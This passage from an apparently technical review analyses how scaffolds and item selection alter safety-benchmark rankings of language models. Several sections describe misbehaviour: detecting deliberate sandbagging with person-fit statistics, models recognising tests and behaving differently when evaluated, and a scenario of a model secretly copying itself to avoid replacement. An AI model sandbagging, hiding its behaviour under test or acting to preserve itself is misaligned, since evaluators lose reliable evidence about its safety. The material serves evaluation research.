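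If we treat Gringras's mix of benchmarks as fixed, only the scaffolds can change the models' ranking. The five models' overall scores in the four configurations then have a between-model variance of about 25 squared percentage points and a model-by-scaffold variance of about 13, which includes sampling error. G is therefore 25/(25 + 13/4), or about 0.89.

Nearly all of that apparent reliability comes from Opus, which led in every configuration. Without Opus, the estimate of G falls to zero, because the other four models change places so much that their averages show no detectable lasting differences. The same benchmark and scaffolds can therefore rank a mixed group of models reliably but fail completely on close competitors.

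### One index or separate scores?

The evidence for a single index is stronger for capabilities than for safety. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. It found a strong general factor, along with smaller factors specific to each benchmark. Ranking the models by the general factor gave an order similar to the leaderboard's (a rank correlation of 0.86). However, only one model in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed there, so even a strong general factor didn't preserve the top ranks, which people care about most.

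Nobody has found a comparable general factor for safety, but an index can be useful without one. A consumer price index combines rent and bread, whose prices need not rise together, and weights them by what households spend. A company could similarly weight safety scores by how much each kind of failure costs it. Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests that look dangerous, of which 100 are, and its users' requests resemble those in the benchmarks. Strict would answer 6 harmful requests and refuse 432 harmless ones, and Lenient would answer 20 and refuse 270. Strict would therefore answer 14 fewer harmful requests but refuse 162 more harmless ones, so it is the better choice if answering a harmful request costs the company more than about 12 times as much as refusing a harmless one.

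Such an index is useful for that company but could mislead another. A public leaderboard has no single set of users or costs, so its weights tend to reflect which benchmarks happened to be available. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite can rank overall safety well enough for some purposes but argue that it can't show which model is safer on any particular attribute. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ask evaluators to report distinct traits separately and to justify the weights in any average.

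A better argument against using a composite to decide whether to deploy a model than Gringras's wide interval for G is that an average lets a good result in one area offset a dangerous one in another. For example, a good score on social bias doesn't make up for helping someone build a weapon. A minimum score for each area would prevent this. The wide interval is only a weak argument because it is equally compatible with a reliable composite.

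Even a single benchmark's score may mix several traits, as HarmBench and WildJailbreak show, and the ranking on it can still change with the scaffold, as Gringras's sycophancy results show. Separate scores also leave some models unranked. A model that leads on every score ranks first under any positive weights, but Strict and Lenient each lead on one score. Testing alone can't settle which of them is safer overall, because someone must first decide how much a needless refusal matters. An evaluator who wants to rank them anyway can at least publish the weight at which the order changes, which here is 56% on harmful requests.

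## What does a rank reversal say about a model's robustness?

A rank reversal is weak evidence that either model's safety behaviour is fragile. One model may have got worse, the other may have got better, or the scaffold may have changed what the benchmark items test. Even when a model's behaviour has really changed, which model looks more robust depends on how an evaluator summarises each model's scores across scaffolds.

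### Mean, worst case and spread

In the IRT equation with model-specific shifts, scaffold s moves model m's trait from θ<sub>m</sub> to θ<sub>m</sub> + δ<sub>ms</sub>. One way to define latent robustness is as the standard deviation of these shifts over the scaffolds in which the model might run, so a smaller value means a more robust model. Robustness in this sense is separate from safety, because a model that gave in to every user in every scaffold would be perfectly robust but very unsafe.

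People choosing a model usually care about both, and there are several ways to combine them. The table summarises Gringras's sycophancy scores (the percentage of items on which a model resisted the user's opinion) across direct prompting and the three scaffolds.

| Model | Mean (%) | Worst score (%) | Range (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 44.7 | 32.2 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.9 | 41.6 | 4.2 |
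| DeepSeek | 35.9 | 30.4 | 11.0 |
| Mistral | 31.9 | 30.0 | 3.4 |
| Llama 4 | 16.8 | 10.8 | 19.0 |

Opus ranks first by mean, GPT-5.2 by worst score and Mistral by range. Opus's lead in the mean is well within sampling error, while GPT-5.2's 9.4 pp lead in the worst score is about three standard errors. Ranking first by range is not a reason to choose Mistral, which gave in to the user on about two-thirds of the items in every configuration. Its small range, like GPT-5.2's, could also be due to sampling error alone, since four scores with the same true rate, each measured on 500 items, would typically span about 4 pp.

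The mean suits a company that knows how it will use a model, if it replaces the equal weights with its own. If the company sends a share w of its requests through map-reduce and the rest through direct prompting, Opus's expected score is 49.0 − 16.8w and GPT-5.2's is 42.5 + 3.3w. Opus is ahead when w is below 32%.

The worst score is more useful to a developer who can't control which scaffolds customers build. But a model's worst score can fall, but not rise, as evaluators add scaffolds, so it is comparable only between models tested in the same scaffolds. The worst score also tends to be one that was lowered by chance.

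Four configurations give only a rough estimate of a model's robustness. Even if they were a random sample of scaffolds with normally distributed shifts, the 95% interval for a model's standard deviation would run from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate.

### Chance, a changed test or fragile behaviour

A reversal due to chance will usually disappear when the evaluator repeats both configurations on new items. Rerunning the old items is a weaker check because it keeps the same lucky or unlucky selection, but it does show how much responses vary between runs, which can be a lot even at temperature zero. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses more than once from the same endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve models), the scores changed on a median of 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items and 25% of TruthfulQA items. The TruthfulQA judge turns a similarity score into a pass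 or fail at a threshold, so small changes in wording can flip the result.

The model behind an endpoint may also change without notice. One endpoint's TruthfulQA results changed on 33.6% of items over two months, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues expected resampling alone to change about 2%. An evaluator who tested direct prompting first and a scaffold two months later could mistake such a change for an effect of the scaffold.

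If the scaffold changed the test, the reversal should shrink when the evaluator restores what the scaffold removed, as mostly happened when Gringras gave the map-reduce workers the answer options. Unrelated tasks can also help show whether the scaffold made the model worse at answering questions in general. If map-reduce had done this to Opus, Opus's score on the control items about AI models should have fallen too, but it rose from 49.2% to 60.0%. This is only slight evidence against a general loss of competence, because the control items have two options and Opus's original score was about what guessing would produce.

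If a model's safety behaviour is fragile, it should fail even when the model has all the information it needs to respond safely, and a person reading the response should agree that it is unsafe. Llama 4's increased compliance with unsafe prompts under map-reduce comes close to meeting these conditions. The final call received the whole request, and the prompts had no answer options that the scaffold could drop. Opus's fall below GPT-5.2 on sycophancy is harder to classify.

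### The user's views in the sub-questions

Under map-reduce, Opus was much more sycophantic on items where its sub-questions repeated the user's views. Those items might have been harder anyway, so Gringras compared each response with the same model's response to the same item under direct prompting. Where the sub-questions left out the user's politics, values and opinions, 241 responses changed from sycophantic under direct prompting to independent under map-reduce, and 176 changed the other way. Where the sub-questions repeated them, 95 became independent and 154 became sycophantic.

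Item difficulty alone can't easily explain that contrast, but something else about the items could, because the models chose which details to repeat. The comparison also pools five models, and Opus supplies a larger share of the items with repeated views than Llama 4 does.

The association seems specific to the user's views. Sycophancy was 60.3% when the sub-questions mentioned none of the three kinds of detail, 70.8% with one and 85.3% with two or more. Mentions of the user's job, location or age made no clear difference.

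The models that repeated the user's views more often also tended to become more sycophantic under map-reduce (rank correlation 0.90). Gringras gives a p-value of 0.037, using an approximation that works poorly with five models. Of the 120 possible orderings of five models, 10 would give a correlation at least this strong in either direction, so the exact p-value is 0.083.

Gringras did not measure how thoroughly models break a question down, but suggests a "sophistication penalty", in which models that do so more thoroughly also carry over more of the user's views. If this is right, Opus partly changed the test itself by writing sub-questions that showed the workers the user's opinion. A company running Opus in this scaffold might then be able to fix the problem by telling the model to leave the user's views out of the sub-questions.

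### Is there a general robustness trait?

If models differed in a general robustness trait, a model that was stable on one benchmark would tend to be stable on others. For each model, Gringras calculated the range of scores across the four configurations on each benchmark, then averaged the ranges. The fourth column below gives that average without sycophancy.

| Model | Average range (pp) | Sycophancy range (pp) | Average range without sycophancy (pp) | Share of the model's variance explained by scaffold |
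|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.1 | n/a | 6 | 0.1% |
| Llama 4 | 13.6 | 19.0 | 12 | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.0 | 4.2 | 17 | 0.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 16.2 | 18.0 | 16 | 2.5% |
| Mistral | 17.3 | 3.4 | 22 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek | 27.7 | 11.0 | 33 | 2.1% |

Gemini looks the most robust. It has no valid sycophancy scores, but its range is also the smallest on the three benchmarks that all six models share. Its scores there are near the top of the scale, so they couldn't rise much, but they could have fallen a lot. Opus fell by about 15 pp from an even higher starting point.

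Among the other five models, those that moved least on sycophancy tended to move most on the other benchmarks, with a rank correlation of -0.7. A general trait would produce a positive correlation, and these models show no sign of one. Five models are too few to establish a negative relationship, since a correlation this strong in either direction would occur by chance about 23% of the time.

Results for changes of format and wording are similarly mixed. Opus had the largest format gap on sycophancy but the smallest loss under the aggressive bias check. GPT-5.2 had the smallest format gap but lost more under the bias check than any model except Mistral. Gringras concludes that a model's stability under one kind of change does not reliably predict its stability under the other.

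The robustness ranking also depends on how the results are summarized. By share of variance, Opus is the least robust model and Mistral is among the most robust, even though Mistral has the larger average range. The variance measure pools the benchmarks first, so a gain on one can cancel a loss on another. Map-reduce also produced most of the largest changes, so all these figures may mainly measure how much that one scaffold affects each model.

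### Depth of encoding

Gringras also compares how stable properties such as truthfulness are, using "depth of encoding" to mean how little a property's score changes with the answer format, the scaffold and the review prompt. By this standard, resistance to sycophancy is the shallowest property, with the largest format gap and large scaffold effects in both directions. Knowledge about AI models changed least, with a format gap near zero and no significant loss in any of 18 model-scaffold pairs. Bias resistance and truthfulness fall between these two.

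Gringras presents this as a description and lists several other possible causes. Some benchmarks may be harder, and models may change their answers more readily on hard items. Scores near either end of the scale have less room to move in one direction. Developers may also have trained some properties more heavily than others. Resisting sycophancy may require a harder trade-off between helpfulness and accuracy, although Gringras notes that this would be hard to distinguish from shallow encoding. The benchmarks differ in several of these ways at once, so the study can't separate the explanations.

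The label is also questionable. The average score on the AI-knowledge items held steady, but map-reduce switched a larger share of answers between right and wrong there than on any other benchmark in the study. Answers based on firm knowledge should not change that often.

Depth also does not predict which rankings will reverse. Under direct prompting, the models' scores span 38.0 pp on sycophancy, the supposedly shallow property, and only 6.6 pp on BBQ. Neither ReAct nor the critic changed the sycophancy ranking. Much smaller effects could reorder the models on BBQ than on sycophancy.

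A related hypothesis is that developers optimise their models to answer direct questions safely in a familiar format, and a scaffold takes the models outside those conditions. This would be a reason to expect fragile behaviour, but Gringras could not test the hypothesis without access to the models' training data.

### Person-fit statistics

A person-fit statistic measures how well one respondent's pattern of answers agrees with an IRT model. As *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) describes, researchers use such statistics to look for fraud in exams and careless answers in surveys. One of the most popular is l<sub>z</sub>. It starts from the log-likelihood of the responses at the respondent's estimated trait, summed over all items:

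l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

It then compares l with the mean and standard deviation that the IRT model predicts for a respondent with that trait:

l<sub>z</sub> = (l − E(l)) / SD(l)

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of two easy items and a 10% chance of passing each of two hard ones. If it passes the easy items and fails the hard ones, l<sub>z</sub> is 0.7. If it does the reverse, l<sub>z</sub> is -6.0, although the score is 50% both times.

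Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether l<sub>z</sub> could detect sandbagging, a deliberate change of behaviour under test. They used 196 HarmBench items and a system prompt that told the model it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Depending on the run, the instruction applied to every item, only to the model's weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They flagged a run if its l<sub>z</sub> was in the lowest 10% of values for 171 ordinary models.

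This test caught 90% of the runs that targeted the weakest category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs with caution on every item, because a model that becomes more cautious everywhere looks like an ordinary model with a higher trait value. A second test, which compared the trait estimated from 40 items with the model's earlier estimate, caught 84% of the runs with caution on every item. Together the two tests caught at least 94% of each type of run. However, all the models were following a prompt, and one trained to evade detection might be harder to catch.

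The same two tests might help diagnose scaffold effects. If a scaffold shifts a model's trait equally on all items, the estimated trait will change but l<sub>z</sub> should stay about the same. Such a shift can reorder models, so an evaluator who checked only l<sub>z</sub> would miss an important cause of reversals. A scaffold might instead make some items harder and others easier for all models, as the critic seems to have done on BBQ. In that case, l<sub>z</sub> should fall for most models when the item parameters come from direct prompting. A fall for most models would therefore suggest that the scaffold changed the test, while a fall for only one would suggest that it changed that model's behaviour on particular items, which the evaluator could then read.

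A low l<sub>z</sub> alone would not identify the cause, because missing options and unreadable answers can also make a model fail easy items. A scaffold that simply made a model worse might also lower l<sub>z</sub>. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) found that weak models produced unusual response patterns more often than strong ones on medical benchmarks.

*Simplicity Above Elegance* explains that l<sub>z</sub> does not follow a standard normal distribution when the trait is estimated, so a textbook threshold can mislead. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoided this by taking their threshold from other models. A scaffold study would need reference models too, preferably run in the same scaffold, and nobody seems to have tried this yet.

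### Do scaffolds hide the test?

Outside such experiments, a model can change its behaviour under test only if it can recognise the test, and current models often can. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked questions about where each came from. The AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, was between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activations of all six models it studied distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts.

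A scaffold could reverse a ranking by hiding the signs of a test from a model that behaves better when it notices it is being tested. A map-reduce worker that receives only "Who was forgetful?" has fewer clues than a model that sees a full item with lettered options. But a critic's instruction to check for bias and sycophancy may be a clue.

Agent scaffolds don't generally seem to keep models from recognizing tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which the AUROC for recognizing tests reached 0.95 on agent transcripts and 0.83 overall. But the agent transcripts came from different tasks than the other transcripts, so the study doesn't show what happens when an evaluator adds a scaffold to the same item, and nobody seems to have published that comparison.

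Researchers also disagree about how much recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that spontaneously mentioned being tested refused more and had inflated safety scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues that found such remarks had little effect on reasoning models' behaviour.

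The effect may depend on the model. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), earlier experiments that manipulated models' test awareness changed their safety behaviour by different amounts and in different directions. Such differences could change the models' ranking. The type of test a model suspects may also matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes models that suspect a capability test from those that suspect a safety test, and warns that a single awareness rate can hide a change in how often models suspect a safety test.

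A reasonable first experiment would be to have each model classify its own transcripts of the same items, run with and without a scaffold. If recognition explains the reversals, the models whose recognition falls most should also have the largest changes in safety score.

### Does safety belong to the model or to the pair?

Researchers disagree about whether a model has a safety level of its own. Some think safety is a fairly stable trait of the model, and that evaluators can estimate both the trait and how much it shifts between scaffolds. Others think only a specific combination of model and scaffold has a safety level.

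Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue in detail for testing the model and scaffold together. They criticise what they call scaffold-generalization, the assumption that a model's answers to written scenarios carry over to its behaviour inside a scaffold. In one of their examples, a model answers a questionnaire item about whether it would secretly copy itself if a safer version were going to replace it tomorrow. An agent in that situation might learn of the replacement from a single email, among others about lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, and nobody would ask it whether it would copy itself. The agent can also take many more actions than a model answering a questionnaire, see their results and keep a memory.

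Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which agents carried out harmful requests that the same models usually refused without a scaffold. In another study, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not in agentic tasks. They describe this evidence as preliminary and the question as open. The evidence also mostly concerns how safe models are rather than how they rank. If every model became equally less safe as an agent, scores from tests without a scaffold would badly understate the risk but could still rank the models correctly.

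Research on coding agents supports both views. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that agent scores mix the effects of the model and its scaffold. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the SWE-bench Pro coding tasks in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. But Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of only 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds for the same model, and only the largest was clearly different from zero. Some failures, such as idle loops in OpenCode, also recurred across models in the same scaffold. Evaluators can attribute failures like these to the scaffold without testing every model-scaffold pair.

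*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) treats the two views as answers to different questions. Evaluators comparing models should give them the same or an equivalent scaffold, while those comparing complete agents can let each use its own. This is sensible, but a shared scaffold gives a ranking only for that scaffold. For example, Opus and GPT-5.2 ranked in a different order on sycophancy when they shared a map-reduce scaffold than under direct prompting.

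The first view is useful to the extent that a model's results in some scaffolds predict its rank in a new one. In Gringras's data, averaging each model's overall scores under direct prompting, ReAct and the critic correctly predicts that Opus will beat the other four models under map-reduce. It predicts the correct order for only one of the six pairs among those four. Many of the gaps are within sampling error, so six pairs aren't conclusive, but the order of these closely matched models under map-reduce had to be tested directly.

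## Can a better choice of items make rankings stable?

Well-chosen items can reproduce a benchmark's ranking with far fewer questions, but nobody seems to have shown that they keep a safety ranking stable when the scaffold changes. Researchers choose items by how well they separate models in one configuration, usually direct prompting. If the models rank differently inside a scaffold, a short test built this way just reproduces the direct-prompting order with fewer questions.

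### How adaptive testing works

An adaptive test gives each model different items, chosen according to its responses so far. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, developed the version that later safety studies use. They first fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks, which gave every item a difficulty and a discrimination. Testing a new model then takes four steps:

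1. Start with a provisional estimate of the model's trait θ, such as 0, the average of the assumed distribution.
2. Calculate how much information each unused item would provide at that estimate, and give the model the most informative one.
3. Score the response and re-estimate θ from all the responses so far, keeping the item parameters fixed.
4. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of items or when the standard error is small enough.

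Suppose every item has a discrimination of 2. The first item has a difficulty of 0, and the model handles it safely. With a standard normal prior, the estimate rises from 0 to 0.52 and its standard error falls from 1 to 0.75. The program then picks an item with a difficulty of about 0.5. An item with a difficulty of -1.5 would provide only 7% as much information, because the model would almost certainly handle it safely. If the model fails the second item, the estimate drops to 0.16 and the standard error to 0.59.

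Hofmann and colleagues tried this on versions of six models saved at different points in training. They checked whether a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another of the same ability. With ten random items and ordinary scoring, the prediction was off by 20.0 ranks on average. Estimating θ from random items cut this to 14.1, and choosing the items adaptively cut it to 10.1. With 500 items, the three errors were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3, so item choice hardly mattered for this purpose. Adaptive choice still roughly halved the fluctuation in scores from one saved version to the next.

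Adaptive selection also avoided mislabelled items. A random set of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive set. Mislabelled items tend to have low discrimination, so the program rarely picks them.

A fixed short test gives every model the same selected items. Spagliardi and colleagues built one by repeatedly adding the item that most reduced the total standard error across the models used for calibration. A fixed test matches each model less closely than an adaptive one, but it is easier to run and its raw scores can be compared directly.

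### Results on safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues applied both methods to six safety benchmarks. They held out ten models at random, calibrated the items on the rest, and compared the held-out models' order on the short test with their order on the full benchmark. They repeated this 70 to 100 times per benchmark. The table shows the average rank correlations at the test size where the adaptive test first reached 0.90. It never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, so the table uses the largest size tried for that benchmark. The last column is the standard deviation of the items' discriminations divided by their mean.

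| Benchmark | Items in full | Items used | Adaptive | Fixed | Random | Spread of discriminations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
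| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The AIR-Bench result is impressive because six items are only about 0.1% of the benchmark. But with 38 items, random selection does almost as well, with a correlation of 0.93 against 0.94 for chosen items. On HarmBench, choosing items gave no improvement over random selection. On SafetyBench, it helped with very small tests (about 0.71 against 0.46 at 19 items), but random selection did equally well at around 70 items and reached 0.90 at about 556.

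Even with a rank correlation of 0.90, about one pair of models in seven is in the wrong order if scores are roughly normally distributed. Among ten models, that is about six of the 45 pairs. The short tests also reused responses that counted towards the full score, so they would probably agree less with a fresh run of the benchmark.

The spread of item discriminations partly predicts where selection helps. An item's information grows with the square of its discrimination, so when the spread is large, a few items can provide much of the information and are worth finding. When items discriminate about equally, random ones should do nearly as well. AIR-Bench fits this explanation, but SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 prompts covering five areas of harm, has the smallest spread and one of the largest gains from selection.

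SafetyBench is the opposite exception, possibly because of its calibration. Spagliardi and colleagues had only 29 models for this benchmark, which left 19 to estimate the parameters of 11,435 items. When they gave models random items but estimated θ with the same fitted parameters, the correlation was 0.97, so the problem seems to come from selecting items by those parameters. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) likewise reports that IRT models of right and wrong answers become unstable when calibrated on few language models.

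Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied more models and found a similar pattern. In each of 20 random splits, they calibrated on three-quarters of the models and tested on the rest. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, rankings from ten adaptively chosen items correlated with the full rankings at 0.92 to 0.94, and those items estimated the full scores with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. With 25 items, the advantage fell to between 4% and 21%. With 50 items, random selection estimated the score at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

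The fixed tests had 25 items for each of the three factors. Compared with random items, they raised rank correlation a lot for truthfulness (from 0.67 to 0.83) but only a little for refusal strictness (from 0.90 to 0.94) and contextual harm (from 0.87 to 0.89).

Only Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a benefit on HarmBench, but the two studies' results don't necessarily conflict. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used fewer HarmBench items and more models, and they measured the benefit by the error in the estimated score, whereas Spagliardi and colleagues compared rank correlations.

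### Overestimated discriminations

Selecting the items with the highest estimated discrimination favours items whose estimates are too high by chance. In the split-half check by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the top AdvBench items kept only 28% of their discrimination without priors and 68% with them.

Even at the better figure, a short test is less precise than its calculated standard error suggests. An item that keeps 68% of its discrimination provides at most about 46% of the expected information (0.68² ≈ 0.46), so the true standard error would be about one and a half times the calculated one. An item that keeps 28% would provide only about 8%. An evaluator who stops an adaptive test once the calculated standard error is small enough could therefore stop too early.

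### Better items and true reversals

These problems concern how well a short test reproduces a full benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that good reproduction doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment. It also doesn't show that the ranking would stay the same if the scaffold changed.

If a scaffold truly reverses the order of two models on a single trait, the model now ahead is more likely to respond safely to each item with positive discrimination. Choosing different items of this kind therefore can't restore the old order, and choosing more discriminating ones would make the reversal clearer.

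Adding items has the same limitation, because it doesn't reduce the model-by-scaffold interaction. Hardy and colleagues calculate that, with the scaffolds in their agent data, even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097.

Item choice can help when a scaffold affects only some of the items. An evaluator could drop the items whose results change under the scaffold and rank the models on the rest. This makes sense if the scaffold has broken those items, for example by removing their answer options, but it could hide a real weakness. In Gringras's data, dropping the sycophancy items on which Opus's sub-questions repeated the user's views would bring Opus's map-reduce score close to its score under direct prompting, but people using that scaffold would still get the sycophantic answers.

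Adaptive tests carry an additional risk because they compare models that answered different items. If a scaffold makes some items harder for every model, two models that answer the same items keep their true order, but in an adaptive test one model may happen to get more of the affected items, and the old item parameters won't correct for that. For example, suppose the changes in difficulty have a standard deviation of 1 and two models take ten-item tests with no items in common. The changes would add a standard error of about 0.45 to the difference between the models' estimated traits. A model with a true lead of 0.3 would then fall behind about a quarter of the time, even with no other sampling error. In practice, models with similar traits would share many items, which reduces the problem, but a fixed test is safer until someone shows that the item parameters hold inside the scaffold.

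### Do item parameters hold in a new configuration?

Item parameters estimated on one set of models may not hold for other models or settings. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that their parameters are specific to the models they evaluated and are not intrinsic properties of the items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that new settings and future models will need their own calibration.

The most detailed test of this kind changes the language of the questions, not the scaffold. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 models translated versions of the same items. The items were mathematics problems in 11 languages (MGSM) and knowledge questions in seven (Global MMLU). The researchers calibrated the items separately for each language and compared the results.

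With the two-parameter model, item difficulty carried over moderately well between languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.48 on MGSM and 0.47 on Global MMLU. For discrimination, the average was only about 0.10, so knowing which items separate models best in one language barely helps predict which will do so in another. Estimation error doesn't seem to be the main cause, because Dhar and colleagues found strong agreement between estimates from two halves of the models within a language.

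They also looked for items whose difficulty changed relative to English by more than the language's general difficulty would explain. On average, these made up 48% of the tested items on MGSM and 32% on Global MMLU.

Selecting items by discrimination therefore transferred poorly across languages on Global MMLU. Dhar and colleagues chose half of its items using results in one language and ranked new models on them in another. The rank correlation with the full test in the second language was 0.88 when they used the Rasch model, which ignores differences in discrimination, and 0.78 with the two-parameter model. On MGSM, both methods gave about 0.95 or more. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and translation changes items differently than a scaffold does. But if discriminations are equally unstable across scaffolds, the items that make short safety tests efficient under direct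 prompting could be no better than average at distinguishing models inside an agent.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) comes closest to testing item choice across scaffolds. It covers eight capability benchmarks and 33 scaffolds. Its selection rule keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, which are the most informative if all tasks have equal discrimination. In one test, Ndzomga chose tasks using results from all scaffolds but one, then ranked the agents in the remaining scaffold.

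The rank correlation with the full benchmark averaged 0.93 across six benchmarks, ranging from 0.90 to 0.98. This suggests that tasks of medium difficulty in some scaffolds remain useful in another. Predictions of the actual scores were less reliable. The share of variance they explained fell from 0.90 when Ndzomga held out one agent at a time to 0.65 when Ndzomga held out a whole scaffold, even with the best selection method for each benchmark.

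However, Ndzomga compared the short and full tests within the same scaffold. The correlations could be perfect even if a model ranked first on both tests in one scaffold and last on both in another. Some of the agreement also comes from shared tasks, because the short tests contain between 30% and 56% of the tasks in the full benchmarks.

### Anchor items

If item parameters change between configurations, an evaluator needs a way to put the results on the same scale. Exam designers do this with anchor items, which appear on both versions of a test. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) explains that analysts hold the parameters of these items constant, which makes traits comparable even when the other items differ.

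It is hard to find anchor items whose parameters stay constant across scaffolds. Suppose a model's estimated trait falls by 0.6 on the anchor items inside a scaffold and by 1.5 on the rest. If the scaffold doesn't affect the anchors, the model has become less safe by 0.6 and the other items have become 0.9 harder. If the scaffold made the anchors 0.6 harder, the model hasn't changed and the other items have become 1.5 harder. Both explanations fit the responses equally well.

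Dhar and colleagues chose as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages. An evaluator could do the same across scaffolds, but stable ranks don't rule out a shift that affects all the anchors equally. Checking that the scaffold passes the whole anchor item to the model would help, as would repeating the analysis with different anchors. A shift that is the same for every model wouldn't affect the ranking, provided all the models run in the same scaffold.

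Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, built sets of anchor items for refusing harmful requests, avoiding over-refusal, resisting sycophancy and following instructions. They had nine open models answer each item 40 times, kept the items that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time, and then fitted a Rasch model. When they removed any one of the nine models and recalibrated, the rank correlation between the old and new item difficulties was at least 0.978, and the removed model's estimated trait moved by no more than 0.08. The scale therefore depends little on which of these models they used, but they didn't test whether it holds across scaffolds.

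### Harder items for current models

Even a stable scale is of little use if its items are too easy for the models an evaluator wants to rank. Hofmann and colleagues note a related problem with items that every calibration model failed. A fixed calibration gives all these items the same maximum difficulty, so it can't properly place a new model that passes some of them.

Wang and colleagues address this by generating new items at the model's level. Their program makes a plain request harder to handle by adding features such as a role-play story or a persuasive rebuttal. It then searches for combinations that the model passes about half the time. The nine reference models also answer the new items, which places those items on the existing scale.

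Their results also show that an adaptive test can change a ranking on its own. They tested five new models on the sycophancy items, first adaptively and then with all 416 anchors. Falcon-H1R-7B led Phi-4-reasoning-plus by 2.40 to 1.78 on the adaptive test but trailed it by 2.47 to 3.13 on the full set. On the full set, both models scored above all nine reference models, in a range where the anchors provide less information. Wang and colleagues designed the new items for such cases. With 50 of these items added, the estimate for Phi-4-reasoning-plus was 2.35 using the adaptively chosen anchors and 2.96 using all the anchors, so the choice of anchors still affected the estimate.

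Harder items would make chance reversals between the safest models less common. But if they are harder because they use role-play or persuasion, the test may also start to measure a different trait, which could change the ranking.

To test directly whether item choice helps across scaffolds, researchers would need many models, perhaps a hundred, to answer the same safety items with and without a scaffold. They could calibrate the items separately in each configuration and compare the parameters. They could then check whether items chosen under direct prompting reproduce the full ranking inside the scaffold better than random items do. They would also need to report how well the two full rankings agree, since a short test that reproduced both perfectly would also reproduce any disagreement between them.

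## How should evaluators cover scaffolds and report rankings?

Evaluators should choose scaffolds that suit the decision their results will inform, and run every model in each scaffold on the same items. They should rank one model above another only if the order holds in every configuration. The ranking will often be incomplete. A dependable complete ranking could require dozens of benchmarks, each run in several scaffolds.

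### Which scaffolds to test

A single fixed scaffold suits a public leaderboard because every model gets the same conditions and another team can repeat the test, but the ranking may not hold in other scaffolds. With Gringras's mix of benchmarks held fixed, the generalizability coefficient G was about 0.89 when scores were averaged over four configurations. The same estimates of between-model and model-by-scaffold variance give 25/(25 + 13), or 0.66, for a test in one scaffold. Both figures depend heavily on Opus.

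A company that has already built its product should test models in that product's scaffold. It doesn't need the ranking to hold in other scaffolds, but its results are of limited use to other companies and go out of date when the scaffold changes. Gringras recommends retesting the model and scaffold together after any change to the architecture or the review instructions.

A developer that releases a model for others to build on can't know which scaffolds they will use, so it needs to test the model in a sample of scaffolds. Every model should answer the same items in every scaffold (a crossed design) so that the evaluator can estimate the model-by-scaffold interaction.

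Nobody has a complete list of scaffolds, so evaluators pick a handful to test. These should include scaffolds that treat the prompt in different ways. Gringras asks for at least one that breaks the task into pieces, such as map-reduce, for any model intended for use as an agent. If every scaffold in the sample passes the whole question to the model, rankings will probably look steadier than they are.

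### How many benchmarks would a stable average need?

Gringras estimates that G falls to 0.251 if the benchmarks are also treated as a sample. Gringras projects that using eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks, instead of four of each, would raise it to 0.51.

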